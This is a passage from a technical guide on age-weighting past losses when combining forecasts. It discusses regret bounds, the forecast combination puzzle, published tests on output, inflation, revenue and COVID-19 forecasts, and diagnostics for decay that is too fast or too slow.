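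In the example where A and B change places after 200 of 400 periods, the deficit at the switch is 0.5/(1 − λ), or 10 for λ = 0.95. The limit is therefore 13.9 + 0.7 + 9.5 = 24.0. The table compares this with the other two methods, with A as the benchmark for the first half and B for the second.

| Method | Periods for B to draw level | Actual excess loss | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, no discounting | 200 | 100 | 100.7 |
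| Recursion, λ = 0.95 | 14 | 7.7 | 24.0 |
| Fixed share, ρ = 0.01 | 7 | 7.8 | 9.3 |

Fixed share has a much better guarantee than discounting but did no better in practice. It reacted faster to the reversal but lost a little in every other period because it kept 2.5% of the weight on the worse forecaster. The guarantee for discounting is loose here because it allows for the worst case in every period, whereas A and B were easy to tell apart.

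The difference in guarantees grows with the length of the record. If the gap between the forecasters is bounded, choosing λ to balance the terms of the identity gives a limit proportional to √(mT). For fixed share under the log score, Jun and Ohn give a limit of order m log(KT). Fixed share loses most of this advantage for bounded losses without enough curvature, because its limit then also grows with √T.

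*Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) proves that a discounted form of least squares with d coefficients has dynamic regret of order d log T + √(dTP), and that no method can do better in general. Here P measures how much the best coefficients move, in terms of the change in past losses. Xie and colleagues reach the same rate with a shorter proof. Without discounting, methods of this type can have regret proportional to T even if the environment changes only mildly. The discount factor that achieves the rate depends on P, as it does in MELO's bound, but the 2024 paper shows that an algorithm can learn this factor as the data arrive.

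Yang, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret*, showed how to keep regret low for all discount factors at once. They write age-weighted regret as a weighted sum of the regrets over recent stretches of the record. For example, if the age weights of the last three periods are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, the weighted regret is 0.2 times the regret in the latest period, plus 0.16 times the total over the latest two, plus 0.64 times the total over all three. These multipliers are the drops from one age weight to the next, ending at zero, so they are never negative, and they add up to 1 when the newest weight is 1. A method with low regret on every recent stretch therefore has low regret under any age weights that never favour older losses, including rolling windows and the quadratic.

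With K forecasters and T periods, fixed share with a rate of 1/t has an excess loss over any forecaster of at most ln K + ln T on every stretch ending at the latest period. The same limit therefore holds for the discounted excess with every λ simultaneously. With ten forecasters after 1,000 periods, the limit is 9.2, compared with 2.3 for the recursion with a λ fixed in advance. At λ = 0.95, the average excess is at most 0.46 per period instead of 0.115, so the guarantee is four times as weak in exchange for not having to choose λ.

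### What regret bounds leave open

A regret bound covers only periods already scored. In the example with A and B, the recursion with λ = 0.95 gives A log odds of 9.5 just before the reversal. If A then gives the outcome a density near zero, the pool's density is about 1/13,000 of B's. The guarantee still holds, because the pool had built up a discounted advantage over B of the same size while A was ahead. The pool's weighted average excess loss can therefore be small even when its next forecast is very bad.

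Shalizi, Jacobs and colleagues (2011) argue in *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* that bounding the expected loss of the next forecast under arbitrary, unknown change "would be tantamount to solving the problem of induction". Kuznetsov and Mohri's theorem bounds the next loss only by adding the discrepancy to the bound. Regret bounds need no such term because they don't bound the loss in the next period.

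Regret is also measured relative to the forecasters in the pool, so if all ten expect an ordinary week and a lockdown begins, the pool can have almost no regret and still be useless. Shalizi and colleagues make the same point about pools assembled before conditions changed, in which none of the forecasters may be much good. During the French lockdown, reweighting the original forecasters still left a large error, but adding the discounted regressions as candidates more than halved it.

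Shalizi and colleagues respond by adding a new model to the pool at regular intervals, trained only on the most recent data, while all the existing models keep learning. The oldest model uses the whole record, which suits a stable process, and the youngest uses only the latest stretch, which suits one that has just changed abruptly. They adapt fixed share to the growing pool and prove a regret bound that still becomes negligible per period if the number of switches stays fixed. On 252 quarters of US output growth, with a new model every four years, the combination of simple autoregressions accumulated only slightly more loss than a more elaborate model, which had the unfair advantage of using a trend estimated partly from later data.

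When the loss is the log score, adding forecasters increases the total loss only slightly if past losses are not discounted. Going from 10 forecasters to 100 raises ln K, where K is the number of forecasters, from 2.3 to 4.6, which adds up to 2.3 to the total loss. With a discount factor of λ = 0.95, however, it adds up to 0.115 to the average loss in every period. Chen and colleagues therefore test whether a forecast has ever outperformed the existing ones before they admit it to the pool.

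Worst-case guarantees are also a poor guide to choosing settings. Pfitzner and colleagues note that the atmosphere, unlike an opponent in a game, doesn't react to predictions, and that the learning rate with the best guarantee may be too cautious for real temperatures. The same applies to ρ and λ. The bounds show which methods avoid very large losses relative to the forecasts they combine, but the forecaster still needs a back-test to find which of these methods forecasts better.

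## What discounting has gained in published tests

Running the same combination rule on the same forecasts with and without discounting shows how discounting affects the errors. Few published tests do this. More often they compare a discounted combination with the plain average of the forecasts, which ignores past losses. A discounted combination that beats the average may do so because it uses past losses at all, whatever their age, and one that does worse may still have gained from discounting.

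### Output growth in seven countries

Stock and Watson combined forecasts of output growth in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. Weigt and Wilfling (2018) describe the design in *An approach to increasing forecast-combination accuracy through VAR error modeling*. Each forecast came from a regression on past growth and one other variable, such as an asset price or the money stock. The forecasts covered GDP and industrial production 2, 4 and 8 quarters ahead. France's GDP was left out because the series was too short, which left 39 cases. The combination methods included the plain mean and inverse-error weights with several discount factors.

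The individual regressions were unstable, and on average they did worse than an autoregression, which predicts growth from past growth alone. Combinations of them often beat the autoregression, but the most successful were those that, like the plain mean, responded least to the regressions' recent performance. This is hard to explain, because past losses should help identify good weights when the data are stable, and recent losses should be especially useful when the data are changing.

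The amount of data partly explains this. When the combined forecasts started in 1981, errors had been recorded since 1973, or for about 32 quarters. With λ = 0.95, those quarters amount to 26 effective losses, or fewer when errors overlap, and some countries had up to 73 predictors to weight. Weigt and Wilfling report that combinations whose weights vary over time did best on these data. This is consistent with Stock and Watson's conclusion if the weights moved only a little, and the method has a setting that controls how much they can move.

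### Discounting inside the models

Clark and McCracken compared ways of coping with instability in macroeconomic forecasts and concluded that fixed rolling windows and discounted least squares "consistently rank among the worst", as quoted in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2011). Model averaging and Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls coefficients toward preset values, ranked among the best. However, these rankings concern the weights on the observations used to fit a model, so they don't show whether a forecaster should discount the losses of past forecasts.

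A vector autoregression with three variables and four lags has 13 coefficients in each equation. With λ = 0.95 and 39 effective observations, estimating them raises the expected squared error by roughly a third. Discounted least squares probably has the same problem, at least in part, when it estimates combination weights.

Eklund and colleagues also derived how much discounting should help. In their model, a series' mean shifts permanently with probability p each period, by an amount with variance s². The squared error from using an outdated mean grows as Tps²/3 if the forecaster averages all T periods, and as 7Tps²/54 if the forecaster averages over all window lengths. This error is about mps²/3 with a window of m periods, and it stays bounded with exponential decay.

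Suppose the mean shifts every 50 periods on average, and the shifts have a standard deviation half that of the noise. After 200 periods, estimating the mean adds 0.34 noise variances to the squared error with the whole record, 0.14 with the average over windows, 0.09 with a window of 40, and 0.08 with exponential decay at λ = 0.95. So exponential decay does best when shifts are permanent and recurring. Eklund and colleagues found, in simulations and on many UK and US economic series, that averaging over windows often improved forecasts, with little penalty where changes were small or infrequent.

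### Simulated forecasters whose accuracy changes

Zhao (2015), in *The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments*, simulated the forecasters' errors directly, which allowed control over when and how their accuracy changed. Each error combined a shared surprise with variance 1 and the forecaster's own bias or independent error. Each simulation lasted 300 periods and had 5 or 30 forecasters.

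One of Zhao's rules weights forecasts by inverse squared error over a rolling window of 24 or 60 periods. Comparing the two windows isolates the effect of a shorter memory, although Zhao did not run the rule on the full record. The table gives mean squared errors relative to that of the plain average of the forecasts, so a value below 1 means the rule was more accurate than the average.

| Change in the forecasters | 5 forecasters, window 24 | 5, window 60 | 30, window 24 | 30, window 60 |
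|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.022 | 1.005 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| One shift in biases | 1.022 | 1.006 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| One change in error variances | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Three changes in error variances | 0.930 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.984 |

The top two rows use small biases and noisy errors, and the bottom two use forecasters whose error variances differ widely. With five forecasters and three changes, the shorter window lowered the squared error by about 2%, but it raised the error by 1.7% when nothing changed. The three changes came after periods 90, 150 and 210, so for most of that time the 60-period window included losses from before the latest change. The 60-period window still beat the plain average by 5%, because old losses were still somewhat informative and the inverse-error rule never moves far from equal weights.

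Zhao also tested a rule with much shorter memory, which follows whichever forecaster had the smallest error in the last period. In these simulations of biased forecasters and changing variances, its squared error was 1.2 to 3.8 times that of the plain average.

Combining a long memory with concentrated weights did no better. Zhao tested exponential reweighting, a form of exponential weighting without discounting. When the error variances changed three times, an outlier-resistant version had 2.1 times the squared error of the plain average with five forecasters and 2.5 times with 30. But the ratios were 2.2 and 2.9 when nothing changed, in the setting of the table's first row, so the lack of discounting can't be the main cause of the poor results.

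Forgetting past losses affects how fast exponential reweighting recovers from a change. In a simulation with large biases that shifted once, in period 181, the relative error of the outlier-resistant version rose by more than 30%, compared with 4% for weighting by inverse squared error. By period 300, the inverse-error rule had returned to its earlier level, while exponential reweighting was still 10% worse than before the shift. Zhao recommends resetting the weights in exponential reweighting to equal values from time to time, which amounts to discarding all past losses at once.

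Zhao then applied these lessons to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using forecasts of GDP growth, two measures of inflation and unemployment up to four quarters ahead. The test made several changes at once. It scored each forecaster over the last five years, reset the recursive weights every five years, and sorted the forecasters into five groups by past accuracy, so that the rules weighted only the five group averages. For all four variables, the combinations improved significantly on the plain average one quarter ahead. Zhao's robustness checks suggest that reducing the number of weights helped much more than shortening the scoring window. Weighting individuals instead of groups raised the squared error by 9.1% on average, while doubling the window to ten years made the gains only slightly smaller.

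### Analysts' revenue forecasts

The cleanest test of exponential decay is van Eijk and Ghosh (2025), *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses*, which combined analysts' forecasts of quarterly revenue for 23 large US-listed technology companies. They learned the weights from the previous 12 quarters and forecast the next one, which gave 24 forecasts per company and 552 in all. They tested each weighting rule with five rates of decay, including zero.

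The benchmark is the consensus, the plain average of all the analysts' forecasts. A combined forecast is a hit if it falls on the same side of the consensus as the actual revenue, and a win if it is closer to the actual revenue than the consensus is. One set of rules optimises smooth approximations of hits or wins, and the other minimises squared error. All the rules include an intercept and constrain the weights to be non-negative and sum to one.

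| Discount factor per quarter | Effective number of losses | Hits, direct (%) | Hits, squared error (%) | Wins, direct (%) | Wins, squared error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no decay) | 12 | 83.2 | 79.7 | 71.9 | 60.5 |
| 0.78 | 7.3 | 82.2 | 80.6 | 71.6 | 61.2 |
| 0.61 | 4.1 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 68.1 | 61.2 |
| 0.47 | 2.8 | 75.5 | 79.7 | 66.8 | 62.0 |
| 0.37 | 2.2 | 75.2 | 78.8 | 65.2 | 60.9 |

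For the direct rules, every increase in decay made the results worse, and the heaviest decay lowered hits by 8 percentage points and wins by nearly 7. For squared error, decay made almost no difference. The best gain in wins, from 60.5% to 62.0%, amounts to about 8 of 552 forecasts, and it is inflated because the best rate was chosen after seeing the results.

The direct rules seem to have learned very little about individual analysts. In an example for Cisco, the rule for wins gave each of ten analysts a weight close to 0.1 and added an intercept of about 0.01. Because the rule works with logarithms of revenue, this amounts to raising the average forecast by about 1%. The rule therefore gained mainly by correcting a bias the analysts shared, and the decay changed how many past quarters went into estimating that correction.

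The rule for hits is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The sum is an intercept plus a weighted average of the logged revenue forecasts. That average usually changes little from quarter to quarter, so the rule comes close to predicting whichever outcome, above or below consensus, was more common in the weighted record. For three of the companies it was right in all 24 quarters at every rate of decay. At the two fastest rates of decay, the latest quarter has 53% and 63% of the total weight, so the rule mostly repeats the latest outcome. This would explain why the hit rates at those two rates are almost the same.

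Van Eijk and Ghosh also let a Bayesian model estimate the decay, with a prior that treated all rates between no decay and a discount factor of 0.37 as equally likely. The estimated discount factors averaged about 0.9 per quarter, and the most probable value was close to no decay. They conclude that there is only weak evidence for discounting revenue forecasts. But the 12-quarter window had already discarded everything older than three years, and the mildest decay in the table halves a loss's weight in under three quarters. The test shows that fast decay hurts, but leaves open whether a gentle decay over a longer record would help.

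### Tests that changed more than the decay

Chen and colleagues used a version of fixed share to combine three forecasts of UK inflation. One was a univariate forecast based on past inflation, one used a large set of macroeconomic series, and one used individual shop prices. Before 2020, the univariate forecast was more accurate than the shop-price forecast at every horizon from 1 to 24 months, and the combination did about as well as the univariate forecast. After 2020, the shop-price forecast was more accurate at nearly every horizon, and the combination had a lower mean absolute error than the univariate forecast at all 24 horizons.

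The combination shifted weight toward the shop-price forecast after 2020, with a peak in 2023. A rule without forgetting would have entered 2020 with years of evidence against that forecast, so the sharing step probably contributed to the gain. The headline result doesn't show how much, because it compares the combination with a single forecaster. Chen and colleagues also compared combinations with and without the shop-price forecast and found that adding it helped only after 2020, but this measures the value of the extra forecaster. Measuring the value of forgetting would involve running the same three forecasts with a sharing rate of zero.

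*From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026) combines forecasts from echo state networks, which are neural networks whose internal connections are set at random. Ensembles of networks that differ in both their random connections and how fast their memory fades reduced the error in forecasting US GDP growth by up to 40% relative to the baseline networks. Most of the paper's combination rules weight all past losses equally, and its theory assumes stationary losses. One version lowers the learning rate as the record grows, but this scales down all past losses equally and doesn't favour recent ones. Only a rule based on a rolling average of squared errors drops old losses. The 40% reduction is therefore evidence for combining varied models, but little evidence for or against discounting older losses.

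Bowman, Silk and colleagues (2020) used age weights more directly in *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions*, which combined forecasts from the groups modelling the epidemic for the UK government. They based the combination weights on the latest 20 days of scores, discounted with λ = 0.9, so the newest day counted 7.4 times as much as the oldest and the effective number of losses was about 15. The average interval scores are given below. Lower scores are better, because the score penalises both wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them.

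| Quantity | Equal shares | Weights with λ = 0.9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily deaths | 58 | 54 | −7% |
| Hospital admissions | 119 | 109 | −8% |
| Hospital beds occupied | 541 | 488 | −10% |
| Intensive-care beds occupied | 192 | 190 | −1% |

The scores cover a few delivery dates in spring 2020. The advantage was not consistent, since on 18 May equal shares did better than the learned weights for deaths, scoring 59.4 against 60.6. Bowman and colleagues ran no version without decay (λ = 1), so the gains may come from the learned weights rather than from the decay.

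A second version tested how long the learned weights stay useful by moving them gradually from their learned values on the first day of the forecast to equal shares on the fourteenth. It scored 115 for admissions and 514 for beds, worse than keeping the learned weights throughout, so recent performance was still informative two weeks ahead.

Decay in their formula also helps new models gain weight faster, even without drift. Each forecaster's weight is proportional to a sum over days of the inverse of its relative score, and a missing day adds nothing. With equal age weights, a new model that is as accurate as the others but has forecasts for only the latest five days gets about a quarter of the weight of a model with all 20 days. With λ = 0.9 it gets about 47%, because the days it missed count less. Bowman and colleagues still found that giving every model an equal share could do better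 when a good new model joined or an existing model changed substantially. One model of deaths in south-east England became the best on 1 May, but the combinations did not give it a high weight until 11 May.

Regression methods performed less predictably on the same data. Quantile regression, which fits each quantile of the outcome to the models' quantiles, scored 106 for intensive-care beds, far better than the 190 scored by the learned weights. For all hospital beds it scored 630, worse than equal weights. It failed most clearly when a group revised its model and the relationship learned from old forecasts no longer applied.

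The election example of Yao and colleagues doesn't estimate how much decay helps either. For the 2016 US presidential race, they learned combination weights from a four-week window instead of using the quadratic age weights they propose, and they did not compare that window with a longer history.

### Why the plain average is hard to beat

Stock and Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple averages do better than more elaborate combinations. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to the error in estimating the weights from a finite record. A simple average avoids this error, although its weights are probably wrong.

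Suppose forecasters A and B share an unforeseeable error with variance 2, and each adds an independent error, with variance 1 for A and 1.5 for B. If w is A's weight and w* the best value, the combination's mean squared error is

error at w* + (w − w*)² × D,

where D is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts, here 2.5. The best weight is 0.6, with an error of 2.600. The plain average is off by 0.1 and has an error of 2.625, so perfect knowledge of the weights would lower the error by only 1%.

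A forecaster who estimates w by least squares, with the weights summing to one, gets a value that varies around 0.6 with a variance of roughly 2.6/(nD), where n is the effective number of losses. Multiplying by D gives an expected extra loss of 2.6/n, which doesn't depend on how much the forecasts differ because D cancels. Discounting reduces n and therefore increases this extra loss. The table also includes inverse-error weights, which vary much less but center on 0.54 instead of 0.6 because they ignore the shared error.

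| Discount factor | Effective number | Least squares | Inverse squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 199 | 2.613 | 2.611 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 2.667 | 2.619 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 2.737 | 2.630 |

Least squares weights beat the plain average, which scores 2.625, at λ = 0.99 but not at λ = 0.95. Inverse squared error weights, which ignore the covariances between forecasters' errors, still beat the average by 0.2% at λ = 0.95 but lose to it at λ = 0.9. This agrees with Smith and Wallis, whose simulations support the common advice to ignore those covariances when estimating weights.

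Now suppose A and B exchange accuracies after a long stable period. Least squares without discounting still gives a weight of only about 0.4 to the forecaster that is now better, and its error rises to 2.700. With λ = 0.95, the error is 2.667 once the old losses have faded. The plain average has a lower error than both, at 2.625. A study would therefore find that discounting helps if it used only undiscounted weights as its benchmark, but not if it used only the plain average.

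The plain average does worse than discounted least squares when the forecasters differ more in accuracy. If the variance of B's own error is 4 instead of 1.5, the plain average has an error of 3.25, and least squares with λ = 0.95 has an error of about 2.87, or 12% less.

### Replies to the puzzle

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) argue in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the usual proof that optimal weights are best treats the weights as fixed numbers. When the weights are estimated, the combination can be biased even if every forecast is unbiased, and its variance is larger than the proof implies. On this view, theory should have predicted the puzzle, and the remedy is to estimate less. Na and a co-author similarly found that the best combinations for US asset returns estimated weights as little as possible or not at all, and that in practice the best of these relied on the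 forecasters' relative past performance. Past losses can therefore still be useful if the rule estimates little from them.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* argues that estimation error does not fully explain the puzzle. People may combine forecasts for adaptation, to match the best single forecaster without knowing which one it is, or for improvement, to beat every forecaster by letting their errors cancel. Using a rule designed for adaptation when improvement is possible can produce the puzzle.

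Zhao's simulations include a case with 30 equally accurate forecasters whose own errors are independent with variance 10. Each has a squared error of 11, including 1 from the surprise they all share, while their plain average has 1 + 10/30 = 1.33. A rule that concentrates on one forecaster therefore has about eight times the error of the average, whichever one it picks. Zhao reports ratios of 5 to 10 for exponential reweighting in such conditions. Discounting would make that rule switch forecasters more often without restoring the benefit of averaging, unless it also flattened the weights, as the recursion of Raftery and colleagues does.

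*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, 2023) argues that the usual tests have little power to detect that one combination is better than another, which favours the simple method. When forecasters estimate the weights in the usual way, the test statistic doesn't follow the normal distribution that researchers assume. According to the paper, forecasters can avoid the low power by using a more efficient estimation method where that is feasible.

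Even with the right distribution, small gains are hard to detect. In the example with A and B, the gap between the squared errors of the plain average and the best fixed combination averages 0.025 and has a standard deviation of 0.51. The average gap would reach two standard errors only after about 1,700 periods. A quarterly study with 80 observations would almost always report no significant difference, whichever method was better.

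Forecasters can also use past errors to correct the forecasts before averaging them. Using Stock and Watson's data, Weigt and Wilfling predict each forecaster's next error from all the forecasters' past errors, add the prediction to the forecast, and take the plain mean. With standard settings fixed in advance, this lowered the squared error of the mean forecast by 5.1%. A version that used hindsight lowered it by 17.9%, which they treat as an upper limit. Their model discounts old data, but the 5.1% is the effect of the whole procedure, not of discounting alone.

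### When decay helped and when it hurt

Discounting gained the most when the forecasters' relative accuracy or biases changed a lot and there were enough data to learn the change. This happened in the French electricity test, where the best single discounted regression had a 41% lower overall error than the undiscounted one, and in Bernaciak and Griffin's simulation.

Discounting had much smaller effects on rules that stay close to equal weights. The shorter window in Zhao's simulations gained about 2% when accuracy changed about every 60 periods and lost about 2% when it didn't change. These rules adapt slowly, but slightly outdated weights add little to their error. Decay matters more for softmax and least squares, which can put nearly all the weight on a forecaster that has stopped being the best, though it also adds more estimation noise to least squares.

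Decay hurt most when it was fast and the record was short. In the revenue test, decay that cut the effective number of losses from 12 to about 2 lowered the hit rate by up to 8 percentage points. Someone combining dozens of forecasters on quarterly data is in a similar position, and Stock and Watson's results suggest staying close to the plain average. The COVID-19 combination also had few effective losses, but it used a cautious rule and scored up to 10% better than equal shares.

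Most of these results are for point forecasts. None of the published tests described here compares stacking on the log score with and without age weights, so the quadratic weights of Yao and colleagues have not been tested this way. Anyone who uses them should compare them with equal age weights in the same stacking procedure, and with the plain linear pool, over the same periods.

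## Signs that the weighting is failing

A long average can hide a recent problem with the combination, so it helps to store each period's combination weights and the signed error of the combined forecast beside the loss table. The sign shows whether a forecast was too high or too low, which squared errors don't.

### Decay that is too fast

When the decay is too fast, the combination weights move even though the forecasters haven't changed. Suppose the owner and the model are equally accurate, with independent, normally distributed errors, and the baker weights them by inverse squared error. With λ = 0.95, noise alone makes the owner's weight vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. With λ = 0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.21, because the latest day has 30% of the total age weight and the effective number of losses is below 6.

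To tell noise from adaptation, the baker can shuffle the rows of the loss table, recompute the weights in the new order, and repeat this a few hundred times. If the real weights moved no more than the shuffled ones, the movement was probably noise. When losses are autocorrelated, shuffling whole weeks or months is better, because shuffling single days makes the noise look smaller than it is.

The obvious remedy is slower decay, and another is to average the learned weights with equal weights. For squared error, a half-and-half average cuts the extra loss from noise in the learned weights to a quarter and keeps three quarters of the ideal weights' gain over equal weights.

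Softmax weights can change sharply even with slow decay, because each new log-score gap enters the log odds almost in full whatever λ is. A gap of 2.2 can move a weight from 0.3 to 0.8 in one period. If that happens often, the forecaster should multiply all the log scores by a constant below one before exponentiating.

Anyone who runs many discount factors at once can also watch the average factor in use. In Bernaciak and Griffin's main simulation, the average discount factor in the first layer was close to 1 in stable stretches and closer to 0 around abrupt changes. If the average stays at one end of the list of factors, the list is too short.

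### Decay that is too slow

A large weight on a forecaster that has stopped being good is a sign that the decay is too slow. Suppose A has led B by a steady gap for a long time, and then B starts to lead by the same gap. Under exponential decay, their weighted records become equal after about one half-life (69 periods with λ = 0.99), whatever the gap. If B's new lead is only half as large as A's old one, it takes about 109 periods.

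A simple check is to compare the forecaster with the largest weight against the others over a short recent stretch, such as the last month. The length of the stretch should come from knowledge of the problem. If it is derived from λ instead, a λ that is too high also makes the check too slow.

The chosen discount factor can get stuck at one value. Bernaciak and Griffin tested a currency portfolio that relied on one model at a time. When they scored each discount factor on its whole history, the chosen factor settled at 0.9 and stayed there. It fell during the 2008 financial crisis and around the Brexit referendum when they instead discounted those scores by a factor of 0.7 per month.

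Adding faster discount rates to the list usually solves the problem. If the date of a break is known, it is enough to discount earlier losses heavily once, on that date. Neither fix helps if the changes keep reversing, as seasonal changes do.

### One extreme outcome

Under the log score, a single period can outweigh months of evidence. Suppose the owner and the model both centre their bell curves correctly, but the owner's standard deviation is 2, the true value, and the model's is 2.5. On an ordinary day the owner's expected log score is 0.043 higher than the model's, and with λ = 0.95 the recursion gives the owner a weight of about 0.69 in the long run.

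Then a coach party arrives and the shop sells 12 more loaves than either the owner or the model forecast. The owner's log score that day is 6.3 lower than the model's, which cancels the owner's expected advantage from 145 ordinary days. The owner's weight drops to 0.6% and takes 39 ordinary days to return to 50%. The model may deserve some credit for allowing for surprises, but one day is weak evidence.

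Recomputing the current weights with each recent period left out in turn shows which periods affect them most. If removing a period changes a weight by 0.2 or more, that period needs a closer look. Its outcome may have been recorded incorrectly.

Bernaciak and Griffin note that the log score severely penalizes forecasts for outcomes they gave low probability, and suggest using another proper score where this is a problem. With the continuous ranked probability score, the coach party would count as much as 18 ordinary days instead of 145. A forecaster who wants to keep the log score can mix a little of a very broad distribution into every forecast. If each forecast becomes 99% bell curve and 1% uniform distribution over 100 loaves, the gap on the day of the coach party shrinks from 6.3 to 0.02, and on any other day the change lowers a log score by at most 0.01. The pool must then use the altered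 forecasts too.

The constant c in the recursion also offers some protection by giving the combined forecast fatter tails. Bernaciak and Griffin expect this to help just after a regime change, before the weights have adjusted, and to make the forecast slightly worse when changes are rare.

### A bias that all forecasters share

The mean of a linear pool always lies between the lowest and highest of the forecasters' means. If the owner, the spreadsheet and the model predict 49, 54 and 51 loaves and the shop sells 60, every linear pool misses by at least 6, however past losses are weighted by age. A run of combined errors in the same direction is a sign of shared bias, although outcomes outside the range of forecasts are common even without bias.

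Bernaciak and Griffin met this problem when they forecast quarterly US inflation with four models, built from past values of inflation and, in most of them, interest rates and unemployment. In some periods all four were off in the same direction. They compared their method with Bayesian predictive synthesis, which treats the forecasts as inputs to a regression whose coefficients drift over time. Its coefficients can be negative and needn't sum to one. Over 100 quarters, the mean log scores were:

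| Method | Mean log score |
|---|---|
| Bayesian predictive synthesis | 0.06 |
| Average of the best two or three models over the last 20 quarters | −0.01 |
| Best single model | −0.02 |
| Bayesian model averaging, no discounting | −0.03 |
| Discounting, one layer | −0.02 to −0.03 |
| Discounting, two layers | −0.03 to −0.04 |

On six dates, the synthesis gave a higher central forecast than any of the four models. Discounting gained nothing, which Bernaciak and Griffin attribute to its quick reactions, which sometimes put too much weight on a model that then scored poorly. The two-layer means differ slightly from the −0.02 to −0.03 implied by the totals printed beside them, but both versions are far below 0.06.

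Allowing weights that are negative or don't sum to one is risky when the forecasts have no shared bias to remove. In the currency test with 32 models, the synthesis scored 21.60, worse than the random walk, even though Bernaciak and Griffin had tried several settings on the test data and picked the best.

### Adding back part of the last error

A cheaper way to deal with a persistent shared error is to correct the combined forecast directly. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, add a fraction γ of the latest combined error:

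corrected forecast = combined forecast + γ × (last outcome − last combined forecast).

In the airline passenger data of Bates and Granger, the better of the two original forecasts had a mean squared error of 188 over the months of 1953, and the plain average of the two had 150. With γ = 0.5, the corrected average had 103. The correction did not help every month. After an error of 21 in March, it cut April's error from 20 to 9.5 but changed May's from −3 to −13.

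If the combined errors have a stable variance, the correction multiplies their mean squared error by

1 + γ² − 2γρ,

where ρ is the average product of neighbouring errors divided by the average squared error. A constant bias raises ρ, so the formula covers bias as well as autocorrelation. With γ = 0.5 the factor is 1.25 − ρ, so the correction helps only if ρ is above 0.25, and it raises the squared error by 25% if the errors are unrelated. In the airline data ρ was about 0.54, which predicts a factor of 0.71. The actual factor was 0.69.

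Liu and Vasnev also simulated breaks. Each of two forecasters' errors depended on that forecaster's previous error, and the strength of that dependence changed after 60 of 120 periods. The table gives the squared error relative to the uncorrected average, first for γ = 0.5 and then for a γ estimated from all past errors with equal weights.

| Dependence of the two errors | Whole record | First 12 periods after the break | Later periods |
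|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.73, 0.74 | 1.14, 1.35 | 1.11, 1.19 |
| Rises from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.64, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60 |
| Falls for one forecaster, from 0.6 to 0.1 | 0.59, 0.58 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.67, 0.68 |

In the first row, the correction looks excellent over the whole record but makes the forecasts worse from the break onward. The estimated γ does worse than the fixed γ after every break because it still reflects the old regime. Weighting the past errors by age would help it adapt.

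The main empirical test used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1969 to mid-2025, with consumer prices starting in 1981. The table gives the root mean squared error of the corrected mean forecast one quarter ahead, relative to the uncorrected mean, with γ = 0.5. The second column and the last two leave out 2020–2022.

| Series | All quarters | Without 2020–2022 | Using an estimate of the current quarter | Using the latest published outcome |
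|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Real GDP | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Consumer prices | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

The pandemic produced enormous errors in unemployment forecasts, and the correction carried each one into the next quarter. The last two columns matter more to anyone who wants to use the method, because the first two rely on an error that can't be calculated in time. Survey participants answer in the middle of a quarter, before the statistical office publishes that quarter's outcome. When Liu and Vasnev replaced the missing outcome with the participants' own estimate for the current quarter, only the unemployment forecasts still improved. When they used the latest published outcome instead, even the best γ gained about 1% for unemployment and practically nothing for the other series.

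The correction therefore works much better for a bakery, which knows today's sales before it forecasts tomorrow's, than for a quarterly survey. If the errors are noisy, an age-weighted average of the last several signed errors gives a steadier correction than a fraction of the latest error.

### Discounting twice

Many forecasting models already discount old data. Some are refit on a rolling window, and others use power-weighted densities, which raise each past observation's likelihood to a power that shrinks with age. When this keeps the differences between the models' losses steady, discounting past losses quickly only adds noise to the combination weights.

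Suppose the expected gap in loss between two models stays at 0.05 standard deviations of the noise, and the noise is independent over time. A weighted average of past gaps then identifies the better model 56% of the time with λ = 0.8 and 76% of the time with λ = 0.99.

Giving older losses less weight is more useful when the models rely on different lengths of history. For example, one model might predict the average of the last 20 days and another the average of the last 250. In stable times the longer average is slightly better. If mean sales then jump by one noise standard deviation, the shorter average becomes better the next day and stays ahead for about 200 days. With a loss memory much longer than that, the combination would shift weight to the shorter average too late to benefit.

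A back-test can separate the effects of the decay inside the models and the decay on the losses with four runs, one for each combination of the two switched on or off. If each helps alone but the two together do worse than either, the forecaster should slow one of them, preferably the loss decay, because it affects the weights of all the forecasts at once. Tuning both rates on the same back-test also makes its result too optimistic.

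### Watching the loss gap

The most informative plot for two forecasters shows their age-weighted loss gap over time, with a band of two standard errors based on the effective number of losses. If the gaps are independent with a standard deviation of 2, and λ = 0.95, the band extends 0.64 above and below the line. If the line fluctuates around a constant level that stays inside the band, the plot gives no reason for fast decay.

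The back-test of the combination needs two benchmarks that use the same forecasts, one with equal weights and one with the same weighting rule but no decay. The learned weights are at fault if the discounted combination loses only to the equal-weight benchmark, and the decay is at fault if it loses only to the undiscounted one. A plot of the cumulative loss differences against each benchmark shows whether a gain built up steadily or came from a single month.

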